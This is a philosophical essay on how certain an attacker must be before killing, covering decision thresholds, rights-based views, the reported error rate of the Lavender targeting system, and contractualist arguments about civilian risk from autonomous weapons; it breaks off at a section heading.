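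Finally, a total can hide how doubtful the individual killings were. Compare two campaigns, each of which kills 1,000 people. In the first, every target is 99 per cent likely to be a combatant. In the second, 980 targets are certain to be combatants and each of the other 20 is 50 per cent likely to be a civilian. The expected toll of each campaign is 990 combatants and ten civilians, so the two are equal on any count of benefits and harms. But Lazar (2015) argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, at the time, that the person was innocent. If he is right, the ten wrongful killings in the second campaign are worse than the ten in the first, and a commander should have called off the 20 doubtful attacks even if the totals were acceptable.

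## How sure one must be, and how often one may be wrong

Double effect sets no standard of evidence, so a soldier who accepts it still needs to know how sure he must be before he fires at a particular person. Suppose a lookout sees a man on a roof with something on his shoulder that could be a rocket launcher or a length of pipe. If he fires, he may kill a civilian, and if he waits, people in the street below may die. He could watch for longer, but he may not have time, and he will eventually have to act on a probability.

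### The rule of doubt

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the modern rules on attacks, requires anyone in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to presume that the person is one. A parallel rule covers houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Neither rule specifies how much doubt is enough. Taken literally, the presumption would apply to even the slightest doubt, and soldiers could hardly ever shoot at a man out of uniform, because they are rarely certain that he is not a civilian.

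Few governments take the presumption literally. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption applied only where substantial doubt remained after a commander had assessed the available information, and that it did not override the commander's duty to protect his own troops. The United States has never ratified the protocol. In 2015 its Department of Defense published a manual denying that customary law contained such a presumption, but under the manual's 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the standard cannot be as strict as in a criminal trial and should be the certainty one can reasonably achieve in the circumstances.

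Lawyers who agree on the presumption can therefore still disagree about a lookout who is 70 per cent sure that a man is a combatant. The presumption does make civilian status the default, so the lookout needs a reason to think that the man is a combatant.

### Weighing the two mistakes

According to Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, leading states, scholars and practitioners have filled the gap with what he calls a Balancing Approach, under which the required certainty varies with the military and humanitarian considerations on each side. Its simplest version fits in one line of algebra. Let *p* be the probability that the target is liable, *W* the moral cost of killing a civilian, and *B* the good of stopping a combatant. An attack has a chance *p* of achieving *B* and a chance 1 − *p* of costing *W*, so its expected value, compared with holding fire, is

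*pB* − (1 − *p*)*W*.

This is positive when *pB* is greater than *W* − *pW*. Moving *pW* to the other side gives *p*(*W* + *B*) > *W*, and so the attacker may fire only if

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *B*).

Only the ratio of *W* to *B* matters.

| Cost of killing a civilian, as a multiple of the good of stopping a combatant | Probability that the attacker must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
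| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

We can also infer a person's values from their conduct. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, imagines a demolition worker, Allie, who blows up a building for profit although she thinks it 80 per cent likely that someone is inside. By going ahead, she shows that she values not killing that person at no more than 1.25 times the profit. By the same reasoning, a commander who attacks someone he is only 90 per cent sure is a combatant acts as though killing a civilian were at most nine times as bad as stopping a combatant is good, whatever he says about the value of civilian life.

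*B* depends on what the combatant would otherwise have done, how soon, and whether somebody else would have taken his place. A man about to fire a rocket into a street and an off-duty army cook may both be liable in the simple sense used here, but stopping the first matters far more. A force that applies the rule consistently would therefore need a lower threshold for the man with the rocket than for the cook.

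### What rights theorists reject

The main complaint also stems from this dependence on the stakes. Suppose that *W* is one death, and that the man on the roof, if he is a combatant, will kill ten people. The threshold is then 1/11, or about nine per cent, so the lookout may shoot someone who is almost ten times as likely to be a civilian as a combatant. Haque argues that the Balancing Approach has such results in a wide variety of situations, and that in some it would permit soldiers to kill people who are almost certainly civilians. He thinks it ignores the moral asymmetries between killing and letting die, and between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally.

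A defender of balancing can try to build the first asymmetry into the numbers. If killing a person is ten times as bad as failing to save one, *W* rises to ten and the threshold on the roof rises to 50 per cent. But if the suspect might kill a hundred people instead of ten, the threshold falls back to nine per cent. Whatever finite weight the defender gives to killing, a larger threat can always lower the threshold further, so weighting cannot produce a floor.

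Haque therefore adds a separate minimum. A soldier may not intentionally kill someone whom he believes to be a civilian, or whom he does not reasonably believe to be a combatant, however much is at stake. Above that minimum, the required certainty still depends on how much harm a mistake either way would do, but Haque counts killing as worse than letting die. For a targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat, he requires conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant, except in rare cases. Soldiers who can't reach the required certainty must hold their fire.

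Kimberly Ferzan, an otherwise sympathetic critic, disputes the floor itself. In *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), she would replace reasonable belief with the civil courts' standard, a preponderance of the evidence, because she thinks relying on beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. Under her standard, the target must be more likely than not to be a combatant. She also argues that anyone who sets the threshold this way should not count the difference between killing and letting die a second time once the threshold is met, and that this difference has little weight anyway when combatants owe special duties to one another. Her standard is easier to apply to a weapon, because a weapon has no beliefs but can produce a score.

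A score may not amount to the kind of belief Haque requires. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. Each spectator is more likely than not a gatecrasher, yet few people think the organiser should win a lawsuit against any one of them on that evidence alone. Similarly, if 60 per cent of the men in a village belong to a militia, and the balance of probability is enough to justify killing, a soldier may shoot any man he meets there. Haque can answer that a statistic about the village doesn't give the soldier a reasonable belief about a particular man. I find that answer attractive, but it would be uncomfortable for anyone who relies on machine classification, because a classifier's evidence about one person consists largely of statistics about people who resemble him.

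Both proposals also set a low minimum. A force that attacked only people who were 51 per cent likely to be combatants would satisfy Ferzan's test, even though 49 of every 100 people it killed would be civilians.

### Doubt that makes a killing worse

Lazar doubts that rights theorists need a special threshold. *In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) considers a standard equivalent to "beyond a reasonable doubt" in criminal trials and concludes that it faces insurmountable obstacles. Lazar prefers to fit rights into decision theory, the theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

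Lazar gives part of the reasoning in a companion paper, *Duty and Doubt*, which imagines a firefighter who may ignore any possibility less likely than one in a hundred. The chance that the weather will turn is higher than that, but he can divide it into a shift of wind to the west, a rise of two degrees, a rise of three, and so on, until each possibility is small enough to ignore. Lazar raises the same worry about giving special weight to the 50:50 line, a view he attributes to Haque. I think the worry is less damaging to Haque's view than to the firefighter's rule. The possibility that the man on the roof is a civilian also divides into smaller ones, in which he is a plumber, a photographer or a boy with a toy. But liability gives a principled reason to count these together, because he has kept his right to life in all of them.

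Lazar's second argument is harder to resist. An expected value is a probability multiplied by a value, so a theorist who wants a stricter verdict in doubtful cases can change either one. He thinks a moral reason for strictness should be reflected in the value. His own reason is the moral claim that doubt about the victim's liability makes a wrongful killing worse, as in the earlier comparison of two campaigns. Lazar first used this claim to explain why killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, even innocent soldiers.

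*Risky Killing* compares two further cases. In the first, a radio report and a view through a telescope make Allie 99 per cent sure that a man on her building is shooting into a crowd. In the second, she sees him only dimly, has heard no report of where the shots come from, and thinks it 20 per cent likely that he is the sniper. Both times she blows up the building and kills Bruce, who was in fact holding a camera with a long lens. Lazar argues that she wrongs Bruce more seriously in the second case. She shows him greater disrespect by acting when he was probably innocent, and she also damages his *security*, the degree to which he can avoid wrongful harm without relying on luck. Someone prepared to kill at 20 per cent would kill him in many more circumstances than someone who waits until they are 99 per cent sure.

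If this is right, *W* is not a fixed number. Lazar thinks it rises at an increasing rate as innocence becomes more likely, but he gives no formula. For illustration, suppose that *W* is nine times *B* when the target is almost certainly a combatant, 18 times when the chance that he is a civilian is one in ten, and 45 times when it is one in five. A curve through these points raises the threshold from 90 per cent to about 93. The increase in *W* is small near certainty and large where the evidence is poor, which is where the simple rule was most permissive. A catastrophic enough threat would still outweigh *W*, however, so a rising *W* does not amount to Haque's floor.

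Lazar also denies that one must always choose the option with the highest expected value. Passing the threshold may permit an attack without requiring it, so a soldier may still let the man go. A weapon programmed to fire at everyone above the threshold will fire every time unless its designers also program it to hold back. Lazar adds that if nobody develops a decision theory for rights, future AI systems will all be consequentialists, judging actions only by their outcomes.

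Lazar's account is also awkward to apply to a weapon. It uses the probabilities that the killer sincerely believes, because only these reveal the killer's attitude to the victim. A weapon has no attitude, so the relevant beliefs must be those of the people who deploy it. A force that had never tested its weapon, and sincerely believed the manufacturer's claims, would then seem to wrong its victims less than one that had measured the error rate and gone ahead. Lazar accepts something like this for individuals who make honest, stupid mistakes. It is hard to accept for an army that could have tested its weapon, because choosing not to measure a risk to other people shows indifference to them.

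### Putting the threshold in the software

A soldier also has some threshold of certainty at which he will fire, but nobody can inspect it. It probably shifts with his fear and tiredness, and he may not know it himself until he fires. Many classifiers give each person a score between zero and one, and somebody has to set the score at which the weapon attacks. Commanders can debate that number beforehand, and investigators can find it afterwards. The same number applies to everyone the sensor scans, so a bad choice affects far more people than one nervous sentry would.

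A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent probability that someone is a combatant only if engineers have *calibrated* the scores, checking that about nine in ten of the people who receive 0.9 really are combatants. A weapon calibrated in one place can be badly wrong in another where combatants are rarer.

Even with perfect calibration, raising the threshold spares civilians but misses more combatants. In the earlier example of the town, the looser setting flags 19 more combatants and 89 more civilians than the stricter one. A commander who chooses the looser setting is in effect deciding to attack these 108 additional people, of whom only 18 per cent are combatants.

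The balancing formula applies to this extra group. With *W* at nine times *B*, attacking them does 801 units of harm for 19 units of benefit. The looser setting would be worthwhile only if stopping a combatant mattered more than four and a half times as much as sparing a civilian, which might be true if each of the 19 combatants was about to set off a bomb in a crowd. An error rate averaged over everyone attacked hides this, because the clear cases offset the doubtful ones near the threshold.

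Since *B* varies between targets, a single setting for a whole campaign is also likely to be wrong. If engineers choose it for men who are firing, it will be too low for men who are asleep, so a weapon that can't tell the two apart needs the higher setting.

### A weapon with no life to defend

Soldiers may fire on weaker evidence partly because waiting could kill them. A machine has no life to lose, which seems to call for a higher threshold. In the formula, *B* includes the protection of the attacker. If that made up half of *B*, removing it would raise a threshold of 90 per cent to about 95. Haque's account of precautions also suggests a stricter standard for machines. He requires soldiers to take as much risk as they need to reach the required certainty, and then to take further precautions unless these would endanger them substantially more than they would protect civilians. That exception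 never applies when no soldier is in danger.

The argument is sound, but it concerns distance more than autonomy. A pilot who flies a drone from another continent isn't in danger either, so he should wait just as long. A machine that guards a barracks, however, protects the people asleep inside, so *B* may be as large as it would be for a human sentry. Some machines also cannot wait long, such as a cheap attack drone that has only a few minutes of battery left and can't circle until the man puts down his pipe. But its owners chose to build it that way, and they can always let it crash in a field instead of attacking.

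Nathan Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, draws a more radical conclusion from the same premise. He accepts, for the sake of argument, advocates' claims that autonomous weapons aim better than people, process information faster, and can move closer to make sure of a target because losing a machine matters less than losing a life. But a weapon with these abilities, he argues, could usually disable a combatant without killing him, for example by shooting him in the leg. The principle of necessity forbids harm beyond what a military purpose requires. So the more capable these weapons are, the less reason there is to make them lethal.

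Wood makes this argument on legal as well as moral grounds. Additional Protocol I prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding bullets, states that disabling the enemy's men is enough. One objection is that soldiers may lawfully kill enemy combatants because of their status. Wood replies that weapons and the people who use them fall under different rules, and that an autonomous weapon is only a weapon. Because states must review new weapons before adopting them, he puts the burden on states to show that lethality brings an advantage.

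His argument also applies to misidentification. Where fighters wear no uniform, some targets will be civilians, which Wood counts as a strong reason to avoid lethal force. A civilian with a wounded leg can at least receive treatment and an apology. Wounding people instead of killing them therefore lowers *W* in the formula, but that also lowers the threshold. If *W* dropped from nine times *B* to twice *B*, a force would need to be only 67 per cent sure instead of 90, and it could justify shooting many more people. More civilians might be wounded than the lethal weapon would have killed, and Wood concedes that some of the wounded would die.

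His conclusion depends on premises he grants for the sake of argument, and existing weapons often fail to meet them. Most attack drones carry explosives, which cannot be aimed at a knee to avoid killing the target. Wood replies that a machine that expects to need lethal force could ask a human for permission, and that if no answer came, it should use only force it does not expect to kill. He then allows the human to give blanket permission for whatever force the machine considers appropriate. I think this concession undoes much of his argument. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon with instructions to attack has already given something very like blanket permission, so Wood needs to explain how specific and how recent the permission must be.

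### When permissible risks add up

Each case so far has involved a single attack. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a difficulty about combining attacks in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). They imagined a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop him only by shooting him. He may intend to kill them, or he may be innocent and unaware of the danger. An absolutist believes that one must never kill an innocent person to save others, however many. Since one can seldom be certain, the absolutist has to allow the shot when the chance of innocence is low enough.

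Suppose the limit is ten per cent and this skier is six per cent likely to be innocent, so you may shoot. On another slope, a second skier, also six per cent likely to be innocent, threatens ten other people, and you may shoot him too. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is nearly 12 per cent, which exceeds the limit. Apparently you may shoot each skier, but not both. Jackson and Smith took this as a reason to reject such limits.

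Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008) that the limit protects each person separately. The first skier can demand that nobody shoot him unless the chance that he is innocent is below ten per cent. That demand is met whatever happens on another slope, so no one has a right against the combined risk. This removes the contradiction and fits the idea that rights belong to individuals. But it also means that the scale of a campaign does not in itself wrong anyone. A force that shot 1,000 such people should expect to kill 60 innocents, and this reply gives no reason to treat the thousandth shot differently from the first.

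Another possible reply is that a person must add up the risks that belong to a single plan. Two lookouts in different streets make separate decisions, but a commander who orders 1,000 attacks makes one, and so does the engineer who sets the threshold for them. The philosopher Johanna Thoma has examined this difference for artificial agents. On this view, the commander could exceed his limit even though each soldier stays within his own. Anyone who holds this view must say where a plan begins and ends, because otherwise the commander could divide his campaign into 1,000 small ones. They also need a different kind of limit from the one in the skiers' case. With an error rate of two per cent, 100 independent attacks have an 87 per cent chance of at least one wrongful killing, and 200 attacks have a 98 per cent chance. A ten per cent cap on that chance would stop the campaign after five attacks,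 and it would stop any human army almost as quickly.

For campaigns of any size, the expected number of wrongful killings is a better measure than the chance of at least one. At an error rate of two per cent, it is two for 100 attacks and four for 200, and it keeps growing after at least one wrongful killing is practically certain. It is also the same whether the errors are independent or all come from one software fault, in which case they may occur in a cluster or not at all.

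The balancing rule already uses expected values, so it avoids the skiers' puzzle. If each attack is worth its risk, so is any number of them together. This makes the rule consistent, but also rather too permissive of large campaigns. The main limit it can place on a campaign comes from a fall in *B*. In practice *B* should fall, because a force that attacks the most dangerous people first will gain less and less from each further attack.

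### A lower rate and more deaths

A force that halves its error rate may also attack more often, because accuracy makes attacks easier to justify and automation makes them cheaper. Suppose that a force makes 1,000 attacks and wrongfully kills one person in four per cent of them, or 40 people in all. A new weapon cuts the rate to two per cent, but the force triples its attacks to 3,000 and wrongfully kills 60 people. When the error rate halves, wrongful deaths rise if the number of attacks more than doubles.

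The force has not necessarily done anything wrong. The new campaign also stops 2,940 combatants instead of 960, and with *W* at nine times *B* its net value rises from 600 units to 2,400. If killing those additional combatants shortens the war, fewer civilians may die overall. But the calculation assumes that stopping the 2,940th combatant is worth as much as stopping the first. If the additional targets are mostly men who would have spent the war guarding a warehouse, the force has accepted 20 more wrongful deaths for very little. A rule that limits only the rate would allow both campaigns, so a sensible limit must also account for the number and value of the targets.

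### Lavender

One unusually specific report of an accepted error rate concerns the Israeli system Lavender. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), Lavender rates people in Gaza by their suspected affiliation with armed groups so that the military can label them as targets. On 3 April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published a long account of the system, which Fortune (2024) summarised the next day. Their reporter, Yuval Abraham, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand involvement in using such tools, according to Common Dreams. Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham, cites this account as the source of the figure of up to 37,000 people on Lavender's list.

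According to the officers' account, reported by Ynet, intelligence staff checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and concluded that it was 90 per cent accurate, and the army then approved its extensive use. An extract from Abraham's report in Longreads (2024) puts the errors at about ten per cent of cases and adds that the system occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, or none. Officers knew this, one source said, and still spent only about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that he was male. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes the claim that the military considered the ten per cent error rate tolerable, and finds no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

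The Israeli military disputes much of this. In a reply to *The Guardian*, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that the database was a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. A military spokesman, Shoshani, said the database exists to aid human analysis and that army directives require analysts to examine each target independently, according to UPI (2024). UPI found the distinction unclear, since Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, which would make a database of suspected Hamas members a list of potential targets.

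The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. An army can require independent analysis while its officers ignore the requirement under pressure, and one of Ynet's sources described constant pressure to provide more targets. The error rate of the attacks, unlike that of the list, depends on how thoroughly analysts checked the names. If they investigated every name, they would have removed many of the mistakes, and the rate among the people attacked could have been far below ten per cent. If they checked only that the target was a man, they would have caught little beyond the women whom the system had marked by mistake. Outsiders cannot question the officers who described hasty checks, and the denial comes from the army they accuse. I find the officers' account more credible on this point because it is detailed and goes against their own interests, but it does not establish how common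 the practice was.

If the sample was representative, and if the ten per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of wrongful killings. The figure may also understate the mistakes if the checkers counted men with only a loose connection to Hamas as correct results, since such a connection is not enough to make someone liable to be killed.

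An average accuracy of 90 per cent also does not mean that the army required 90 per cent certainty about each person. If the 20,000 highest-rated names were 98 per cent reliable, the other 17,000 would be only about 81 per cent reliable. With *W* at nine times *B*, the higher-rated group would pass the balancing rule comfortably, but the rest would fail. To apply the rule, the army would have had to consider each person's rating, which a yes-or-no list with an average accuracy discourages.

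The army's reported use of the list makes even the higher figure hard to defend. According to Abraham, a second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list so that the army could attack them at home at night with their families. A man at home is not about to kill anyone, so on Haque's view the attackers would need conclusive reason to believe that he was a combatant, and a one-in-ten chance of error is far too high to meet that standard. The balancing rule is almost as hard to satisfy, because *B* is low for a junior member who is asleep.

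The calculation must also include the target's family. If an attack will cause further harm *C* to the people around him, whether or not he is a combatant, the threshold becomes (*W* + *C*) / (*W* + *B*). Once *C* is as large as *B*, the threshold reaches one and no degree of certainty is enough. If *W* is still nine times *B*, an attack that is sure to kill one relative is therefore impermissible even when the target's identity is beyond doubt, unless a collateral death counts for less than a ninth of a mistaken killing.

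## When it is fair to put civilians at risk

A certainty threshold governs each attack separately, so it does not settle how the risk of mistakes should be distributed among the people who live where a weapon operates. Suppose an army can choose between two weapons, each of which will kill ten civilians a year by mistake. The first spreads the risk evenly over a province, while the second puts nearly all of it on one valley. People in the valley can object to the second weapon because they bear nearly all the risk, an objection nobody has to the first. Whether their objection is justified depends on when it is permissible to expose people to a risk of death without their consent.

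### Paralysis and adding up

Most people accept that there is a right not to be killed, but it is less clear that there is a right not to be exposed to a risk of being killed. If that right covered every risk, however small, nobody could permissibly drive a car or fly a plane over a village, because either might kill someone who never agreed to the danger. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. But if there were no such right, someone who played Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger would not wrong the stranger as long as the chamber turned out to be empty.

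*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways rights theorists could try to avoid paralysis. They can say that a risk violates a right only above some threshold, or they can deny that rights are absolute and hold that anyone who infringes one owes compensation. According to the article, both proposals have serious practical problems, and without an adequate account of where the threshold lies, paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk imposition.

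Utilitarians permit a risky activity if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, so a few road deaths do not rule out driving. But the total does not depend on whether the people at risk are also the people who benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with modern life but lives under the flight path between two cities and is killed by falling aircraft debris. Even before the accident, he faced a risk with nothing to gain from it. One possible reply is that he too benefits from living in a society where people may pursue their own goals, some of which put others at slight risk. Even if this reply works within a society, it fails in war, because a foreign army's freedom to pursue its goals does not benefit the civilians it may kill.

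### Judging a risk beforehand or afterwards

Contractualists have tried to find a position between paralysis and adding up harms and benefits across people. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right only if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People object on their own behalf, so the small complaints of many cannot be combined to outweigh one person's serious complaint. A contractualist would therefore save one person from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of people a headache. This protects individuals, but it could lead back to paralysis, because driving is sure to kill somebody, and that person's complaint is much more serious than anyone's complaint about having to walk.

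Whether it is fair to put civilians at risk depends largely on whether their complaints are considered before or after the outcome is known. *Ex post* contractualists consider how things turn out, so whoever dies has a complaint against dying. *Ex ante* contractualists consider each person's prospects before anyone acts, and give a complaint less weight the less likely the harm is. Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with an example that Rüger (2018) retells in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* to argue against that view.

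In one thought experiment, a virus will kill a million children unless someone produces one of three vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives every child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. The third cures 999,000 children and does nothing for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify from their genes. About as many children die with the second vaccine as with the third.

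An ex post contractualist has to choose the first vaccine, since a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick thinks this is a mistake. Suppose that for one of the children, Ann, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The first vaccine is then worth 8 to Ann, and the second 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would pick the second, and the same is true for every other child, so the choice can be justified to each of them. The third vaccine can't be justified to every child, because nobody who cared about one of the 1,000 would pick it. Scanlon once defended the ex post view but has since moved away from it, and Rüger notes that Scanlon credits an early version of Frick's article for the change.

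Rüger replies with a variation. The doctors test the children and find exactly 1,000 for whom the third vaccine will not work, but then a computer failure destroys the names. As far as anyone knows, each child again has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, so the ex ante view permits the third vaccine. If somebody recovered the names, the view would again forbid the third vaccine, though nothing about it or the children would have changed.

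In a second example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of them reinforced. He will kill everyone unless you choose which boxes he shoots at. If he shoots at the ordinary box, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the other 25, their occupants will survive with permanent scars that lower the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5 on the same scale. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected value of 9.62 when the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 when he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, you should then let one person die to spare 25 people their scars. Rüger considers this the sort of adding up that contractualists wanted to avoid.

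A defender of the ex ante view could accept this result, since every hostage would have asked for it. But *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the view also cannot explain why victims of a permitted risk should receive compensation. If the risk was in the victim's interest when others imposed it, it is hard to say what they still owe the victim.

Other contractualists combine the two perspectives. Two cases from Frances Kamm show the appeal. Many people think that a city may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills, but that it may not forbid ambulance drivers to brake for a pedestrian in the road, even when braking would kill five patients on board. The ratio of deaths is the same, but the second policy requires a driver to run over a particular person. Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, considers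 a principle that may help here, which gives weight to the aims an action is in principle consistent with, whatever the person actually intends. A city that lets ambulances speed can still aim at the safety of every pedestrian, but a city that forbids its drivers to brake cannot. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes instead to count both the harms people end up suffering and the risks they live under.

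### The case for demanding perfection

Many defenders of autonomous weapons argue that machines would kill fewer people. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) also argues that such weapons can be permissible, but without comparing death tolls. It starts from ordinary engineering. How reliable a bridge must be depends on what it costs to build, how valuable it is, how much harm a collapse would do, and who would suffer. This required reliability is the bridge's *tolerance level*. A bridge might have to carry five-tonne vehicles and withstand an earthquake of a certain size, but not rainfall that comes once in 300 years.

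Some products cannot be judged by a single failure. If a malaria drug may cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000, a regulator has to count cases across many patients to tell whether it meets that standard. The same is true of an autonomous weapon if its tolerance level permits some attacks on civilians, which might be, for example, one civilian for every 100 combatants.

A tolerance level is *strict* if it permits no failures at all. Simpson and Müller set out a case for strictness before rejecting it. It concerns a war in which only country B has autonomous weapons, and it runs roughly as follows:

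1. The weapons expose country A's civilians to a new risk of wrongful death.
2. The civilians have not consented to this risk, nothing could compensate them for losing their lives, and they gain nothing from the weapons.
3. B's soldiers do gain, because machines take their place in combat. B has in effect moved risk from its own soldiers to A's civilians.
4. Anyone who imposes a risk on others must take all reasonable precautions, and must do so in a way that is justifiable to each of them by reasons that he or she has.
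5. B cannot justify to A's civilians a risk that benefits only other people.
6. So B may use only weapons that never kill civilians wrongfully.

Simpson and Müller compare A's civilians to the animals in *The Wind in the Willows*, in a version where only toads own cars. Rats, badgers and moles always walk, so they risk being hit but never benefit from driving.

Lenman calls the fourth premise the Precaution Thesis. He thinks those who impose a risk must reduce it for each person, not just in total, "aiming any precautions we take at the safety of each affected person". To show the difference, he imagines 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that about 40 will die if nobody intervenes. Policy E halves everyone's risk. Policy F nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but makes it five times as high for the remaining million. F leads to 11 expected deaths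 and E to 20, yet F seems objectionable because it endangers some people to make others safer.

### Simpson and Müller's reply

Simpson and Müller accept the Precaution Thesis but reject the claim that A's civilians gain nothing. Without autonomous weapons, these civilians would still be at war, facing human soldiers, who also kill the wrong people. Let r1 be a civilian's risk of wrongful death from an all-human force, and r2 the risk from a force that includes autonomous weapons. If r2 is lower than r1, the civilian is better off facing the force with autonomous weapons.

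They illustrate this with a valley that sometimes floods and drowns villagers. The council builds a dam upstream, which creates a new danger because it could burst. But if the dam is less likely to drown people than the floods were, every villager is safer, and none has reason to object that the danger is new.

That leaves the inequality between B's soldiers, who no longer face any danger, and A's civilians, who still do. Simpson and Müller add two policies to Lenman's two. All five rows below concern the same 20 million people.

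| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy G is unequal but, unlike F, it raises nobody's risk, and it makes half the population safer than under E. An egalitarian could still prefer H, which has the same number of expected deaths and shares the risk equally. Simpson and Müller agree that the Precaution Thesis would require H if it were available. They argue that H is not available in war, because the machine removes the danger to B's soldiers and cannot do the same for A's civilians. The choice is then between leaving everyone at their present risk and adopting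 something like G. Anyone who rejects G because it is unequal would have to think it wrong to rescue some people whenever one cannot rescue all, and they point out that Oskar Schindler would have acted wrongly by that principle.

Simpson and Müller conclude that the tolerance level need not be strict, but r2 must be lower than r1. It must also be as low as is technologically feasible, because a higher r2 would mean neglecting a reasonable precaution. They expect some weapons to meet both conditions, such as machines that fight in the air, under water or in nearly uninhabited country, and machines that attack only armoured vehicles and artillery, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures.

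The reply does show that a risk is not wrong just because it is new and the people exposed to it never consented. But A's civilians never consented to B's infantry either, and they gain no more from it than from B's machines. If the argument for strictness were sound, it would therefore prohibit human armies too, so only a pacifist could consistently use it against machines.

### Whether the human army is a fair baseline

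The comparison with the dam is weaker, because B causes the risk that its infantry poses, while nobody causes the rain. Suppose instead that the council floods the valley every spring to irrigate its own land, drowning one villager in 1,000, and now offers to install a better sluice that would cut the deaths to one in 5,000. The villagers would prefer the new sluice, but they could reasonably say that the council should stop flooding them.

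If B is the aggressor, its soldiers should not be in country A at all, and r1 should be zero. If r2 is lower than r1, that shows only that B could commit the same wrong with fewer victims. This still matters to the people who would otherwise die, and it gives a government that is going to wage an unjust war anyway a reason to use the weapons that endanger civilians less. But the comparison cannot justify the war. Simpson and Müller call their conditions necessary, not sufficient, so they can accept this. At most, their argument shows that if using the human force was justified, using machines is too.

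A baseline can also be too lenient when the cause is just but the army fights badly. Suppose B's infantry shoots carelessly and exposes each civilian to a risk of 1 in 500, when proper care would reduce the risk to 1 in 2,000. A new weapon with a risk of 1 in 1,000 would pass if the baseline were how the infantry fights now, even though it is twice as dangerous as infantry taking proper care. With that baseline, the worse an army behaves, the easier it is for its machines to pass.

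The second condition may not correct this, because engineers might have done everything feasible to improve the weapon and still not have got the risk below 1 in 1,000. It would help to make the first condition stricter by defining r1 as the risk from a human force that takes the care it owes to civilians. Regulators would find that risk harder to measure than the record of a real army, because they would have to agree on how much care soldiers owe. But without some such standard, the comparison can reward misconduct.

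### Wars that would not have happened

Both r1 and r2 assume that there is a war. If machines make a government more willing to go to war because it risks fewer of its own soldiers, that assumption hides part of the risk to civilians. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that country B will attack country A with human forces in the next decade, and that each civilian in A would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongful death. In peacetime, each civilian's overall risk is therefore 1 in 10,000. Autonomous weapons halve the risk during a war to 1 in 2,000, but B's government no longer fears losing its own soldiers, and the chance of an attack rises to 30 per cent. The overall risk is now 1.5 in 10,000, so civilians are less safe than before even though a war would be less dangerous to them.

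These figures are only illustrative, and nobody can reliably measure how a new weapon affects the likelihood of war. Simpson and Müller consider the *threshold objection*, as writers on drones call it, to be serious, but they do not build it into r2. They also cite counterarguments by Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu, who have written about using unmanned vehicles in humanitarian interventions. A government that fears casualties may stand by during a massacre, but it might step in if it could use force with less risk to its own soldiers. So a lower threshold could save civilians in some countries while endangering those in others, such as countries with aggressive neighbours.

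Greater accuracy may also lead an army to attack more often within a war, so a manufacturer's figure for wrongful deaths per attack cannot show that the first condition holds.

### How low is feasible

Taken literally, the second condition demands too much, because the lowest feasible r2 for any weapon comes from leaving it switched off. Simpson and Müller presumably mean the lowest risk compatible with the weapon's military purpose, but then somebody has to decide how much of that purpose to give up for a further reduction in risk. Their bridge example raises the same question. They think building a bridge to survive a once-in-300-years flood would waste resources, though engineers could do it. If cost can justify a weaker bridge, it is not obvious why feasibility alone should set the standard for a weapon. The difference may be that travellers use the bridge themselves, whereas the civilians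 had no say in the weapon and will seldom share in the savings.

In *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, Biggar (2023) agrees with Walzer that the permissible risk to civilians varies with circumstances. He concludes that there is no absolute number engineers could program into a weapon to make its attacks proportionate. This is compatible with a tolerance level if the level works only as a ceiling. A regulator could refuse to license any weapon above it, and a commander would still have to ask whether a weapon below it was safe enough for the operation at hand.

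### Soldiers' safety and foreign civilians

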